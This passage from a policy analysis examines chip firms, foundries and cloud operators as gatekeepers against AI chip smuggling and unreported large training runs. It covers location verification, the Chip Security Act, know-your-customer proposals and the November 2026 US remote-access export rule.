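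The successful gatekeepers also had less to find out themselves. Brand owners told the card networks which sellers were selling counterfeits, and fraud victims told banks which transfers to freeze. Both groups had a financial reason to look for the wrongdoing and to complain if nothing happened. Banks searching for launderers don't have this help, because no victim comes to them to report a drug dealer's deposit. Andersen had enough information to guess how WorldCom might cheat, but no outsider could tell that Andersen hadn't checked.

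Company-formation firms are a useful comparison because their task was simple. They only had to ask customers for a passport, yet firms in some countries did so reliably while firms in others, under the same international standard, did not. Cost doesn't explain the difference, since firms in poorer countries did better than those in rich ones. Supervision probably explains more of it. But customers can choose where to form a company, so careful checks by firms in Jersey did little to stop them from forming one elsewhere.

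## Chip designers, foundries and chip sellers as gatekeepers

Spammers could replace a web address within minutes but had trouble replacing a bank. For a barred company that wants AI chips, the foundry is probably the hardest supplier to replace. TSMC made more than 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips as of 2023, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Nvidia is also hard to replace, though less so than it was. Mills (2026), in *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling*, puts Nvidia's share of China's market for AI server chips at roughly 95 percent in 2022 and 55 percent in 2025, when Chinese chipmakers had 41 percent.

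A regulator could therefore influence most of the world's supply of advanced AI chips by dealing with a handful of companies, all of which have a lot to lose. That largely satisfies the condition on cost, but difficulties start once the chips leave the factory.

### What a seller can see

A chip company can refuse an order, but it has very little control after delivery and often doesn't deal with the final user. Jacob Feldgoise co-wrote *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, he tells Tavenner that each sale between the designer and the final user is an opportunity for smuggling. Most of these chips are also made outside the United States, so American investigators have few chances to intercept them.

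The seller knows the buyer, the quantity and the stated destination, but not what the chips will be used for. That can be enough to expose a careless smuggler. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling AI servers to China. A Bangkok firm reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of them. *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) points out that those servers would need more than 100 megawatts of data-center capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred. Anyone who compared those figures had reason to ask where the servers were going. In most of the alleged cases that Grunewald reviews, a little-known company ordered and received far more chips than its business seemed to need.

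A more careful smuggler could spread the orders among many small buyers. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate records to trace how restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China. The routes include shipments through Southeast Asia and purchases by universities. When a university buys only a few servers, it is hard to tell apart from other universities.

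Governments don't necessarily check buyers better than chip companies do. Mills reports that the US Commerce Department approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to a Chinese firm whose Beijing office appeared vacant and whose owners had links to a fund on the department's blacklist. A visit to the office might have raised doubts, and a chip company with local staff could visit as easily as the government could.

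### Shopping further down the supply chain

Having only a few chip designers doesn't prevent gatekeeper shopping if smugglers can get chips without approaching a designer. Chinese financing documents indicate that Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China. According to Grunewald's account of the filings, which Moonshot disputes, the servers belong to a drone distributor that bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Nvidia would presumably have refused to sell banned servers to a Chinese liquor company, but the company didn't have to order them from Nvidia.

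Visa and Mastercard dealt with a similar problem by penalizing the banks that served spammers. Nvidia could do the same to distributors, which probably need its chips more than it needs any one of them. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, similarly recommends that chip companies strengthen their own checks, require similar checks from every distributor they supply, and report to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) on what they have done. It also suggests that BIS require notice whenever a controlled chip is exported or changes owners, which would give investigators a record to follow if a distributor sold chips to the wrong customer.

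A barred firm can still buy Chinese chips instead. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, find that even the US decision to allow H200 sales doesn't appear to have changed China's push to build its own AI industry. But Chinese chips still seem to be an imperfect substitute. Grunewald estimates that smuggled chips and chips rented abroad together make up almost half of China's AI compute, and few companies would pay smugglers if Huawei's chips were as good and as plentiful.

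### How many chips reach China

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers bring into China, and the estimates vary widely. CNAS put the number for 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. Tavenner cites a later estimate of more than 450,000 for 2024 and 2025 together, which would be enough for one or two of the most powerful AI supercomputers of early 2026.

Estimates of how many chips are smuggled usually start with the known cases. Indictments and news investigations have revealed more than ten smuggling schemes, which set a minimum. Researchers at CNAS and Epoch AI, a research group, used statistical models to estimate what investigators had missed. Their estimates depend heavily on the assumed detection rate. For instance, if the known schemes moved 100,000 chips, the total is 200,000 if half of all smuggling goes unnoticed, but 1 million if 90 percent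 does.

Trade records can help estimate chip smuggling without anyone having to catch the smugglers. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap of roughly $3 billion would buy nearly 90,000 chips at around $34,000 each, the average price implied by one large buyer's purchases. Two countries' trade figures can disagree for innocent reasons, such as different rules for goods that only pass through a port. But this method covers a single route, so even an accurate figure would be well below the total.

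The ranges are too wide to show whether smuggling rose or fell from year to year, but they suggest that existing checks miss a lot of it. Even CNAS's median estimate for 2024 is several times the 36,000 chips in ByteDance's Malaysian plan.

### Would a chip company turn down the money?

Nvidia gets a small share of its revenue from official sales to China. Mills puts it at 9 percent in fiscal 2026, and by May 2026 the company's outlook for the quarter assumed no revenue from data-center chips there. But those figures probably leave out much of what Chinese companies spend indirectly, by renting Nvidia's chips from Southeast Asian firms that buy them.

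The best-documented example is Megaspeed, a nominally Singaporean company with close ties to China. Grunewald reports that it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. It rented chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was generally legal. US officials suspect that some of the chips also went to China, which Megaspeed denies.

Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 and found about 86,000 of the chips but not the other 50,000. After visiting more warehouses, it said it had identified "substantially" all of them, but didn't say how many were there. Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data-center operators, but two of them said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. The audit shows that a chip company can inspect a customer when it has to. But Nvidia did so only after the US government asked, when Megaspeed had already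 bought billions of dollars' worth of hardware and become an official Nvidia partner.

A chip seller's executives can also have personal conflicts of interest, such as a close relationship with someone at a customer. As at Andersen, the customer's share of revenue won't reveal this kind of conflict.

A chip company's willingness to refuse a customer also depends on demand from other customers. In a hypothetical case, selling to a suspicious buyer would earn the company $2 billion in profit. If another customer would take the same chips for $1.9 billion in profit, refusing costs only $100 million. With a 10 percent chance of getting caught, a fine of just over $1 billion would make refusing more profitable than selling. If no other customer wants the chips, the fine would have to exceed $20 billion. Chip companies may therefore be fairly good gatekeepers during a shortage and much worse ones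 in a slump, when they most need the sales.

### The Foundry Due Diligence Rule

A foundry, like a chip seller, can be deceived about its customer. CSIS describes allegations that Huawei, which is subject to US export restrictions, used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC. TSMC had the chip designs, but a design doesn't show who will get the finished product.

Under an ordinary export control, a foundry needs a license if the chip is a restricted type. If the foundry has only the customer's word for what the chip is, it has a reason not to ask many questions. The Foundry Due Diligence Rule, which BIS issued in January 2025, reverses this incentive by presuming that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-center chip unless the designer has trusted status or the foundry can show otherwise. A foundry that remains uncertain about the chip now risks losing the order.

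The rule originally accepted a count of fewer than 30 billion transistors as evidence that a chip wasn't restricted, with conditions on who packaged the chip and where. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors, while a high-end phone processor has around 20 billion. The transistor limit is good gatekeeper design because a foundry can estimate the number of transistors in a chip it makes but can't follow that chip around the world. The rule also covers companies that assemble and test chips, because otherwise a designer could order several small pieces and have another company join them into one powerful processor.

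The presumption burdens honest designers. An established company with trusted status would hardly notice it, but a startup with a large, unusual chip has to overcome it first, and a cautious foundry might prefer to serve someone else. The rule also doesn't help if a front company obtains trusted status, since the foundry then has less reason to question its orders. A US rule of November 2026 narrowed the ways designers without trusted status can overcome the presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

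### From bouncer to chaperone

A foundry or chip seller normally acts as a bouncer. It checks a buyer before the sale, and a buyer that passes can then send the chips anywhere. Location verification is meant to make the chip company a chaperone, which keeps monitoring where the chips are after the sale.

The most discussed method of checking a chip's location uses a "ping". A trusted server at a known location sends a message to the chip, the chip replies with a digital signature that identifies it, and the server measures the delay. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 5 milliseconds, the signal traveled at most 1,500 kilometers there and back, so the chip must be within 750 kilometers. That rules out mainland China, which is more than 2,000 kilometers away.

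A slow reply proves much less about a chip's location than a fast one. A reply after 30 milliseconds could come from a chip 4,500 kilometers away, about as far as Beijing, or from one across the street on a congested network. A smuggler can add delay but can't remove it. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that adding delay would produce a suspiciously wide range of possible locations, which could alert regulators.

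A chip's identity is easier to fake than its distance. The chip proves its identity with a secret key stored inside it, and Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to the chip might be able to extract the key. A smuggler could then put the key in a decoy in Malaysia while the real chip runs in Shenzhen. They propose identifying each chip by the physical quirks of its hardware instead, and their method re-identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy in small tests. That is promising, but a regulator would have to identify hundreds of thousands of chips, some of them owned by people trying to defeat the test.

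IAPS's 2024 proposal, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, suggested that a software-only system for verifying chip locations would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) reports that a rudimentary version already works on the H100, and that chip manufacturers could deploy the system through a firmware update.

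Nvidia has developed its own location verification technology, which it planned to offer customers as an optional update, according to *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips*. Smugglers won't install it, but it could still help if nearly all honest customers did, because investigators could then concentrate on the rest. If only a few did, a missing update wouldn't help investigators identify smugglers.

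Even with a compulsory location ping, a chip seller would be mostly a whistleblower rather than a full chaperone. A company that learns its chips are in Shenzhen can report the problem and refuse to sell the customer any more, but it can't repossess the chips.

### What CSET found

CSET's assessment of these methods is the most thorough, and it is more cautious than the early proposals. Its researchers compared physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation (including GPS and pings) on whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In the interview with Tavenner, Feldgoise says that only pings and physical inspections meet all four criteria. The other methods aren't secure enough, and some also fail on accuracy or verifiability.

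The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them. The results depend on the simulation's assumptions, but a result that holds in every scenario is less likely to depend on any one of them. CSET still recommends inspections as a supplement, because someone has to investigate suspicious pings.

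This combination can work even if the pings miss many smugglers. Suppose five of 100 foreign data centers have sent chips to China, and inspectors can visit only ten centers a year. If they choose at random, they will find one of the five every two years on average. If pings flag ten centers, including three of the five, inspectors who visit those ten will find three in one year, which is six times the random rate even though seven of the ten flags were wrong.

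CSET concludes that location verification would have a "feasible but non-trivial cost". It would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but CSET also thinks the method has serious shortcomings that have received too little attention. Feldgoise says nobody can know how much smuggling it would deter. He argues that the realistic aim of enforcement is to disrupt large smuggling rings, because stopping every shipment would be impossible.

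The report also recommends making one body responsible for knowing where each chip is supposed to be, even after the chip changes hands several times. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. If each reseller were responsible only for its own customers, a chip could disappear from the records after the third sale. For the servers that send and receive the pings, CSET prefers a third party certified by BIS, to avoid conflicts of interest. The concern is justified, because a chip company that ran the servers would be collecting evidence against itself, like the employers in Arlen's argument.

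### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of location verification. A bipartisan group of eight lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in the House in May 2025 (Reuters, *US lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026.

Inspections of the buyer's site, attestations by companies, and ping-based signals from the chip are the bill's three main ways to track exported chips. The Commerce Department would decide which to require. They differ greatly in strength. A company that lied when it bought the chips can lie again in an attestation. An inspector can count the machines, though the count may be unreliable if the owner knows when to expect a visit. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the committee's text specifies only "periodic"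 audits, which would allow visits on a predictable schedule. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise, but the objection is sound, and the department could meet it by scheduling visits at random.

The most useful part of the bill may be its reporting requirement. Companies would have to tell BIS whenever the chosen method fails to confirm that a chip is still in an allowed place, with some time allowed for repairs. As in the foundry rule, the burden is on the company, so a chip that stops responding counts as a problem even without proof of smuggling. This could produce many false alarms, because chips break and data centers go offline. If BIS doesn't have enough staff to follow up, the reports could go unread, like the bank filings.

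The bill would give the department up to a year after enactment to impose the first requirements, compared with 180 days in the original version. Rehman calculates that stronger mechanisms might not become mandatory for about four years.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor of the bill, told *MIT Technology Review* in November that the reaction of Nvidia's representatives in private technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarizes the interview, adds that Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to requests for comment.

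Foster supports the bill, and his is the only account of those conversations, but it fits with Nvidia's own work on location software. The association is right that nobody has tried pings on this scale against determined smugglers, but this is a better argument for a trial period than for rejecting the bill. CSET proposes a trial period in which companies could use any adequate method before BIS settled on a standard. Calling the bill's requirement "infeasible" is harder to defend, since the bill also allows audits, and Nvidia has already carried one out at Megaspeed.

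Another objection is that tracking could create new security weaknesses. Hoefer makes this argument in *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* and prefers better customer vetting, closer supervision of resellers and more monitoring of cloud services. The concern is reasonable, since any added software can have flaws. But vetting happens before the sale and can't reveal that a buyer later moved the chips.

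Nvidia has also said it wants no "kill switches" in its chips. *The Chip Security Act*, a defense of the bill by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for it, quotes a clause stating that the law doesn't require them. This may have made the bill easier to pass, but it also leaves the chip company unable to withhold anything after delivery. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill under which an advanced chip would need a license to operate, verified before it could connect. That would restore the power to block, but a mistake or a hacker could then shut down a lawful customer's data center, a risk like the one Zittrain saw in remotely disabled software.

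The Chip Security Act was one of three chip bills that lawmakers considered adding to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quoted a December 3, 2026 Politico story reporting that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had endorsed a group of chip measures for the bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that his approval was the last that congressional leaders needed to attach three export-control bills, and that the text could appear within days. As of December 5, Congress had not passed the package.

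### Which wrongdoing chip companies can stop

Chip companies are best suited to keeping barred foreign firms from acquiring hardware. The firms at the top of the supply chain are few and solvent, and they can check buyers against a blacklist and consider whether the size of an order makes sense. A fixed duty probably suits them better than open-ended liability. It could require them to check buyers, hold distributors to the same standard, track exported chips and report any that disappear. Inspectors would have to test those checks, since Megaspeed became an official Nvidia partner under Nvidia's own procedures.

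Location checks are much less useful when the barred firm rents chips instead of buying them. Under ByteDance's Malaysian plan, every chip would have stayed in the data center that ordered it, and every location check would have confirmed this. The November 2026 remote-access control gives chip sellers a reason to ask data centers who their customers will be, but only a data center's operator can see who its customers are later.

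An unknown actor who wants to train a dangerous model could rent chips or buy them. An order for tens of thousands of chips would be conspicuous, and the seller might be the first to notice. Sales records could also help indirectly. The Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department record the location and user of every exported advanced chip. With that record, a regulator would know which foreign data centers were large enough to train a powerful model and could ask their operators what was running there. Rehman would make the record compulsory, which seems sensible if the government wants to use it this way.

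When a known developer breaks a safety rule, chip companies can offer little help beyond the same records. These might show that the developer owns far more compute than it has reported, but not whether it ran a required test.

Chip designers, foundries and chip sellers can do almost nothing about the misuse of finished models, because they can't tell which of their chips a fraudster's request will run on.

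## Cloud and data-center operators as gatekeepers

A chip seller loses control of its chips on delivery, while a cloud operator rents out machines that stay in its own building. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, based their case for customer checks on this difference. Nobody can recall an exported chip, and a buyer can combine many small purchases into a large cluster. A cloud customer can use a chip only during the rental, and the operator can measure, limit or cut off that use.

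When Egan and Heim wrote, the US government restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could legally use the same chips through the cloud. US cloud companies didn't have to verify their customers' identities. A bill in Congress would have prohibited this remote access. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban because they expected it to reduce American cloud companies' market share and push China to develop its own technology or rent elsewhere. They proposed a know-your-customer (KYC) scheme modeled on the one for banks. Operators would identify customers who use more than a set amount of compute, keep records on them, and report any who match a high-risk profile supplied by the government. New export rules could also stop operators from supplying compute above that threshold to companies on the Entity List.

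The argument for renting out chips rather than selling them assumes that somebody monitors their use on the government's behalf. US officials can find out how much compute a Chinese firm uses if it rents from an American cloud company with a duty to report, but only the operator knows if the firm rents from a new Malaysian company with no such duty.

### Four jobs for an operator

Heim and colleagues later described four roles an operator could play. A securer protects the developer's model and data from theft. A record keeper records how much compute each customer used. A verifier checks customers' identities and some facts about what they are running. An enforcer restricts or cuts off customers who break the rules.

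Most of this work fits Kraakman's three roles. An operator acts as a bouncer when it checks identities before renting out chips and turns away anyone who fails. It acts as a chaperone when it keeps checking whether a customer's use of compute matches what the customer told the regulator, provided it can threaten to end the rental. Record keeping supports both roles, but it makes the operator a whistleblower only if the records reach the authorities. Heim and colleagues treat reporting separately.

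A government could require operators to keep records and hand them over only when an investigator asks. The records would still help investigators trace the people responsible after an incident, and this approach would avoid the large volume of mostly unread reports that banks produce. However, it wouldn't warn anyone in advance.

Security differs from operators' other gatekeeping tasks because the customer is the potential victim. Customers will leave if thieves get in, so operators already have a commercial reason to protect them well.

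### What the bill and the hardware reveal

To bill a customer, an operator has to know how many chips the customer rented and for how long. Egan and Heim point out that this is enough to calculate how many operations the customer could have performed. The number of operations is the usual measure of the compute used to train a model.

A customer that rents 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 60 days gets 7.2 million chip-hours. Even if every chip ran constantly at its top rated speed for 8-bit arithmetic, they could perform only about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. A more realistic figure, for 16-bit arithmetic at 40 percent of the rated speed, is about 10²⁵. Executive Order 14110 set its reporting threshold for most models at 10²⁶, so the operator would know from the invoice alone that this rental didn't reach it. Billing records are better for ruling out a training run above the threshold than for proving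 one, because a customer who rented enough chips to train a very powerful model may have used them for something else.

The next step is to find out whether the customer was training a model or running a finished one. Heim and colleagues think operators could probably develop ways to tell from basic data on how the hardware is used. A large training run typically keeps thousands of chips busy and exchanging data for weeks, while a chatbot's workload rises and falls with the number of people using it. But the two have become harder to tell apart, because developers now do part of their training by having a model generate huge numbers of answers, as a finished model does, and rewarding the good ones. Heim and colleagues also list deliberate evasion as a problem that researchers still have to solve.

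| Question about a customer | Where the operator would look | Can it find out? |
|---|---|---|
| Who is it? | Identity documents, payment details | Usually, unless a shell company hides the owner |
| How much compute has it used? | Billing records | Yes |
| Is it training a model or running one? | Patterns of hardware use | Probably |
| What data did it train on, and did it run a required test? | The customer's code and data | Not without access to them |
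| What can the model do, and what is it for? | The model itself and the customer's plans | Not from billing or hardware data |

The last two rows contain most of what a safety regulator wants to know. A model for designing medicines and one for designing poisons could use the same number of chips in the same pattern. The amount of compute is the best available substitute for this information, because models trained with more compute are typically more capable. But it becomes a worse substitute over time as developers find ways to reach the same capability with less compute, so Egan and Heim would have the government reassess the threshold regularly. Lowering it would catch more of the dangerous models, but also many more ordinary customers.

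### Confidential computing

An operator could learn more by reading its customers' code and data, but few customers would accept that. A developer's code and model weights may be worth billions of dollars, and the operator may be a competitor. Operators have instead limited their own access by offering confidential computing, in which special hardware keeps data encrypted or isolated even while a chip is processing it, so that the operator can't read it.

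This makes content inspection nearly impossible, but it needn't affect the top rows of the table, because the operator still knows whom it bills and how many chips it has switched on.

The same hardware might eventually help a regulator, because it can produce a signed statement about which program ran inside the protected area. Heim and colleagues suggest that, with more research, customers could use such statements to prove detailed facts about their work without revealing anything else. For example, a developer might show that it ran a particular safety test on a particular model while keeping the model secret. The operator would then only need to check the proof, which is much easier than judging the model.

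An honest developer would have good reason to provide the proof, but someone training a dangerous model in secret would withhold it. The method would therefore work against secret training only if operators had to refuse large amounts of compute to anyone who did not provide the proof.

Under an actual-knowledge standard, confidential computing could also protect operators from liability, because it prevents them from seeing what their customers do. Operators would then have a legal as well as a commercial reason to sell it. A duty based on customers' identity and compute use is harder to escape, because operators need that information to bill them.

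### A few large customers

A bank has to look for money launderers among millions of accounts, but Heim and colleagues' scheme would cover only operators with large-scale AI infrastructure and customers whose workloads cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more. If a thorough check cost $20,000, as in the earlier example, it would add 0.04 percent to the bill of a customer spending $50 million. The operator could afford to visit such a customer's office, and lawful customers would hardly notice the expense.

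But although having few customers to check makes the checks easier, refusing one of them can lose an operator a lot of revenue. No single spammer mattered to Visa, whereas a customer spending $50 million matters to almost any cloud operator. A small operator may depend entirely on one such customer, as Aolani nearly did on ByteDance. The largest American cloud companies can refuse a customer more easily because they have thousands of others. They also have a reputation to protect and plenty of money to pay a fine. Microsoft itself had proposed customer checks for AI before Egan and Heim published their scheme. A large company may tolerate such a duty partly because it burdens smaller competitors more, but that doesn't make its checks any worse.

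Even the largest cloud companies may be reluctant to police the leading AI developers. In 2024, Heim and colleagues described close partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI, and between Anthropic and both Amazon and Google. These cloud companies had also invested in the developers they supplied.

Investing in a developer can add to a cloud company's conflict of interest. For example, a hypothetical cloud company makes $2 billion a year in profit from renting chips to a developer and owns 15 percent of that developer, which is worth $400 billion. If cutting off compute would reduce the developer's value by a tenth, the cloud company would lose $6 billion on its shares, three times its annual profit from the rental.

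Investors have some reason to supervise a developer, because they lose money if it pays a huge fine or causes a scandal. They may also get information that an ordinary supplier wouldn't. So they are probably better at pressing a developer in private to fix a problem than at reporting it. But they have little reason to protect bystanders from harm that nobody would trace back to the developer.

When a developer owns its data centers, there is no outside operator to act as gatekeeper. Both papers also allow for rules on in-house compute, but a company that reports on its own training runs is regulating itself. The government would need inspectors or sales records from chip companies to check those reports.

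Many arrangements fall between renting and owning. In guidance on an export rule it later scrapped, BIS recognized that one company may own a data center, another may own the chips, and others may provide security or use the compute. A landlord that supplies only a building and electricity knows roughly how much power its tenant uses but may have no access to the machines. A law that put the duty on "the data center" without saying which company it meant would make it easy for each to assume that another was responsible.

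### Customers who go elsewhere

A customer that an operator refuses, or that wants to avoid being checked at all, can look for another operator. It can also rent from several at once, so that none of them sees a large customer. Dividing the work slows the exchange of data between chips and requires several contracts instead of one. But an operator that follows every rule could still host part of a dangerous training run without noticing.

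This resembles the fraud that neither the auditor nor the law firm could see alone. Egan and Heim therefore say a compute threshold needs cooperation between operators, and between operators and the government. They also want the government to explain how operators can share information without breaking antitrust law, since competitors that exchange customer details might look like a cartel. Operators could avoid most of that problem by each reporting their largest customers to one agency. The agency could then add up each customer's compute use, but only if the operators had traced that customer's accounts to the same real owner.

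Foreign operators are the bigger problem. Egan and Heim thought a US scheme could have broad influence for a while because most cloud companies were American when they wrote. Heim and colleagues believe long-run success depends on other countries adopting similar rules, because AI work would otherwise move to places with weaker oversight. The Malaysian plan fits that concern, except that ByteDance had no strict rule for cloud operators to escape, since the United States had proposed one in 2024 but hadn't put it into force.

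### The 2024 proposal to identify foreign customers

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that US cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. Each company would have had to run a "customer identification program" to collect details such as names, addresses and means of payment, and make sure that its foreign resellers did the same. Companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal did not cover domestic customers, and Heim and colleagues recommended extending the record keeping to those who use compute on the scale of the most advanced models.

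Cloud companies and their trade associations objected to the cost. Many customers open an account online within minutes, and an operator can't tell which of them are foreign without asking everyone. The companies also warned that foreign customers would move to foreign competitors and that serious criminals would get through using stolen identities.

The cost objection is strong against this version because the identity checks applied to small customers too. A check that costs $50 is a serious expense when the customer pays $10 a month for a website. The objection is much weaker against a scheme limited to the largest users of AI chips. Cloud companies were also right that stolen identities would defeat simple checks, but an operator can investigate a customer far more thoroughly before renting out thousands of chips than before renting out a small web server.

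The Commerce Department hadn't finalized the proposal when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the basis for the reports on AI training, in January 2025. The identity checks were also based on an order Trump had signed in January 2021, so the department could still have gone ahead with them. It apparently hasn't, and US cloud companies still have no general duty of this kind.

### Customer checks as a condition of buying chips

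The US government has instead attached customer checks to the sale of chips. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how officials review applications to export certain chips, which made it possible to sell Nvidia's H200 to China. One condition is that the final recipient must use rigorous KYC procedures to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. The applicant must also give BIS a list of remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose ultimate parent company has its headquarters there.

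Placing conditions on access to chips solves a jurisdiction problem. The United States can't easily fine a foreign data center, but it can deny chips to an operator that doesn't accept the conditions.

The buyer makes most of these promises before the chips arrive. A list of remote users can't include customers who sign up a year later, so screening them depends on the buyer's own checks, which US officials may find hard to inspect if the buyer is in China. The license for the firm with the vacant-looking Beijing office gives little reason to trust the checks on buyers, let alone buyers' checks on their own customers. The condition also applies only to chips that need such a license. Aolani's plan involved a company outside China buying chips for use outside China, so the government needed a different rule to cover it.

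### Why renting was legal

BIS stated in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Export law covered the machine but not a remote customer's use of it.

The rules therefore drew a strange distinction between buying chips and renting them. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* explains that, from November 2023, BIS required a license to export advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even for use in another country. ByteDance therefore couldn't freely buy Blackwell chips for its own data center in Malaysia, but it could rent them there from Aolani. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Wall Street Journal account of how Malaysian data centers became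 a key source of Nvidia compute for China's leading AI companies. He objects to treating this as a scandal, since the US government had mostly chosen this system. He has a point, and it implies that operators like Aolani hadn't failed as gatekeepers, because nobody had made them responsible for controlling access.

### The November 2026 rule

The government changed course with BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, 2026. In a press release, BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, and that it was meant to bring remote access into line with the existing controls on shipping chips.

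Its main provision, section 744.24, requires a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips when the party doing so has "knowledge" that they are for a data center that will give a significant amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or to a company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one. BIS decides on applications case by case. The section doesn't directly forbid anyone to rent out chips.

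The duty therefore falls first on the chip seller, a gatekeeper that has to police another gatekeeper, the cloud operator. Before Nvidia or Aivres ships servers to Aolani, it has to find out whom Aolani intends to serve. If Aolani intends to serve ByteDance, the seller needs a license.

The seller's knowledge soon goes out of date, however. An operator might buy chips for a Malaysian bank and rent them to a Chinese developer the following year. The rule treats this change of use as a transfer that needs its own license, and the duty falls on whoever makes the transfer, such as the data center's owner or operator. Morrison Foerster adds that this applies even if the company that has the chips took no part in the original sale. The seller therefore acts as a bouncer at the time of sale and the operator as a chaperone afterward, which fits each one's duty to what it can see.

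US export law defines "knowledge" more broadly than actual knowledge. The definition includes being aware that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness when a company deliberately avoids the facts. The rule also requires sellers and data centers to investigate their customers, including who indirectly owns or controls them. In effect, this is closer to a negligence standard, and as with negligence, it is uncertain what will count as a "robust" investigation.

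### How many chips the threshold allows

The rule defines a significant amount of computing power as more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it can perform per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* includes a White House estimate that 26.9 million TPP equals roughly 1,700 advanced chips, which implies the same TPP per chip.

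Twelve million divided by 15,800 is about 760, so an operator can provide Chinese companies with up to about 760 H100s before section 744.24 applies. The H200 has the same processing speed and the same limit. Nvidia's Blackwell chips have a TPP of roughly 36,000 to 40,000, depending on the version, so their limit is between 300 and 335 chips. Four of the 72-chip racks in the Malaysian plan would stay below the threshold and a fifth would exceed it. The full plan, with 500 racks, was more than 100 times the threshold, and the Indonesian deal behind INF Tech's chips was about seven times the threshold.

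The threshold is low compared with what the most powerful models need. At 40 percent of their rated 16-bit speed, 760 H100s would take more than 10 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, while ByteDance's 36,000 Blackwell chips could do it in about five weeks. A Chinese university or small company can still rent a useful number of chips without a license, but any operator renting to a major Chinese developer will almost certainly need one.

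Egan and Heim had recommended a threshold based on the total number of operations. The official measure, TPP, instead reflects how fast the chips can work, regardless of how long the customer keeps them. A company that rents 700 H100s for three years stays below the limit, although it can do more work than one that rents 7,000 for three months. The advantage of TPP is that a seller can apply it before delivery, when nobody knows how long the customer will stay.

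### Linked data centers, recommendations and the deadline

An operator could try to stay below the threshold by splitting a customer's chips among several buildings. The rule therefore adds up the chips in "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If two linked sites each held 400 H100s for a Chinese customer, neither would reach the limit alone, but they would count as one site with 800, which is above it.

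The counting method also matters when an operator has several Chinese customers. Ten customers with 100 H100s each would exceed the limit only if the operator had to count their chips together. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on the aggregation rules, and operators with several sites to consider separating the chips that serve Chinese customers from the rest. The definition of linked sites is unlikely to help much when a customer rents from two unconnected companies that don't know about each other.

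The exemption for commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses which videos a social media user sees next, may cause more trouble than the arithmetic. BIS requires no license for these systems because it doesn't consider them a comparable threat to national security. But recommending videos is ByteDance's main business, and ByteDance also develops advanced AI models. An operator could accurately count the chips it rents to ByteDance and still not know whether they were training a recommender or a language model, because billing and hardware data reveal little about purpose. It would have to rely on ByteDance's word, a contract, or some technical proof that operators don't yet commonly ask for.

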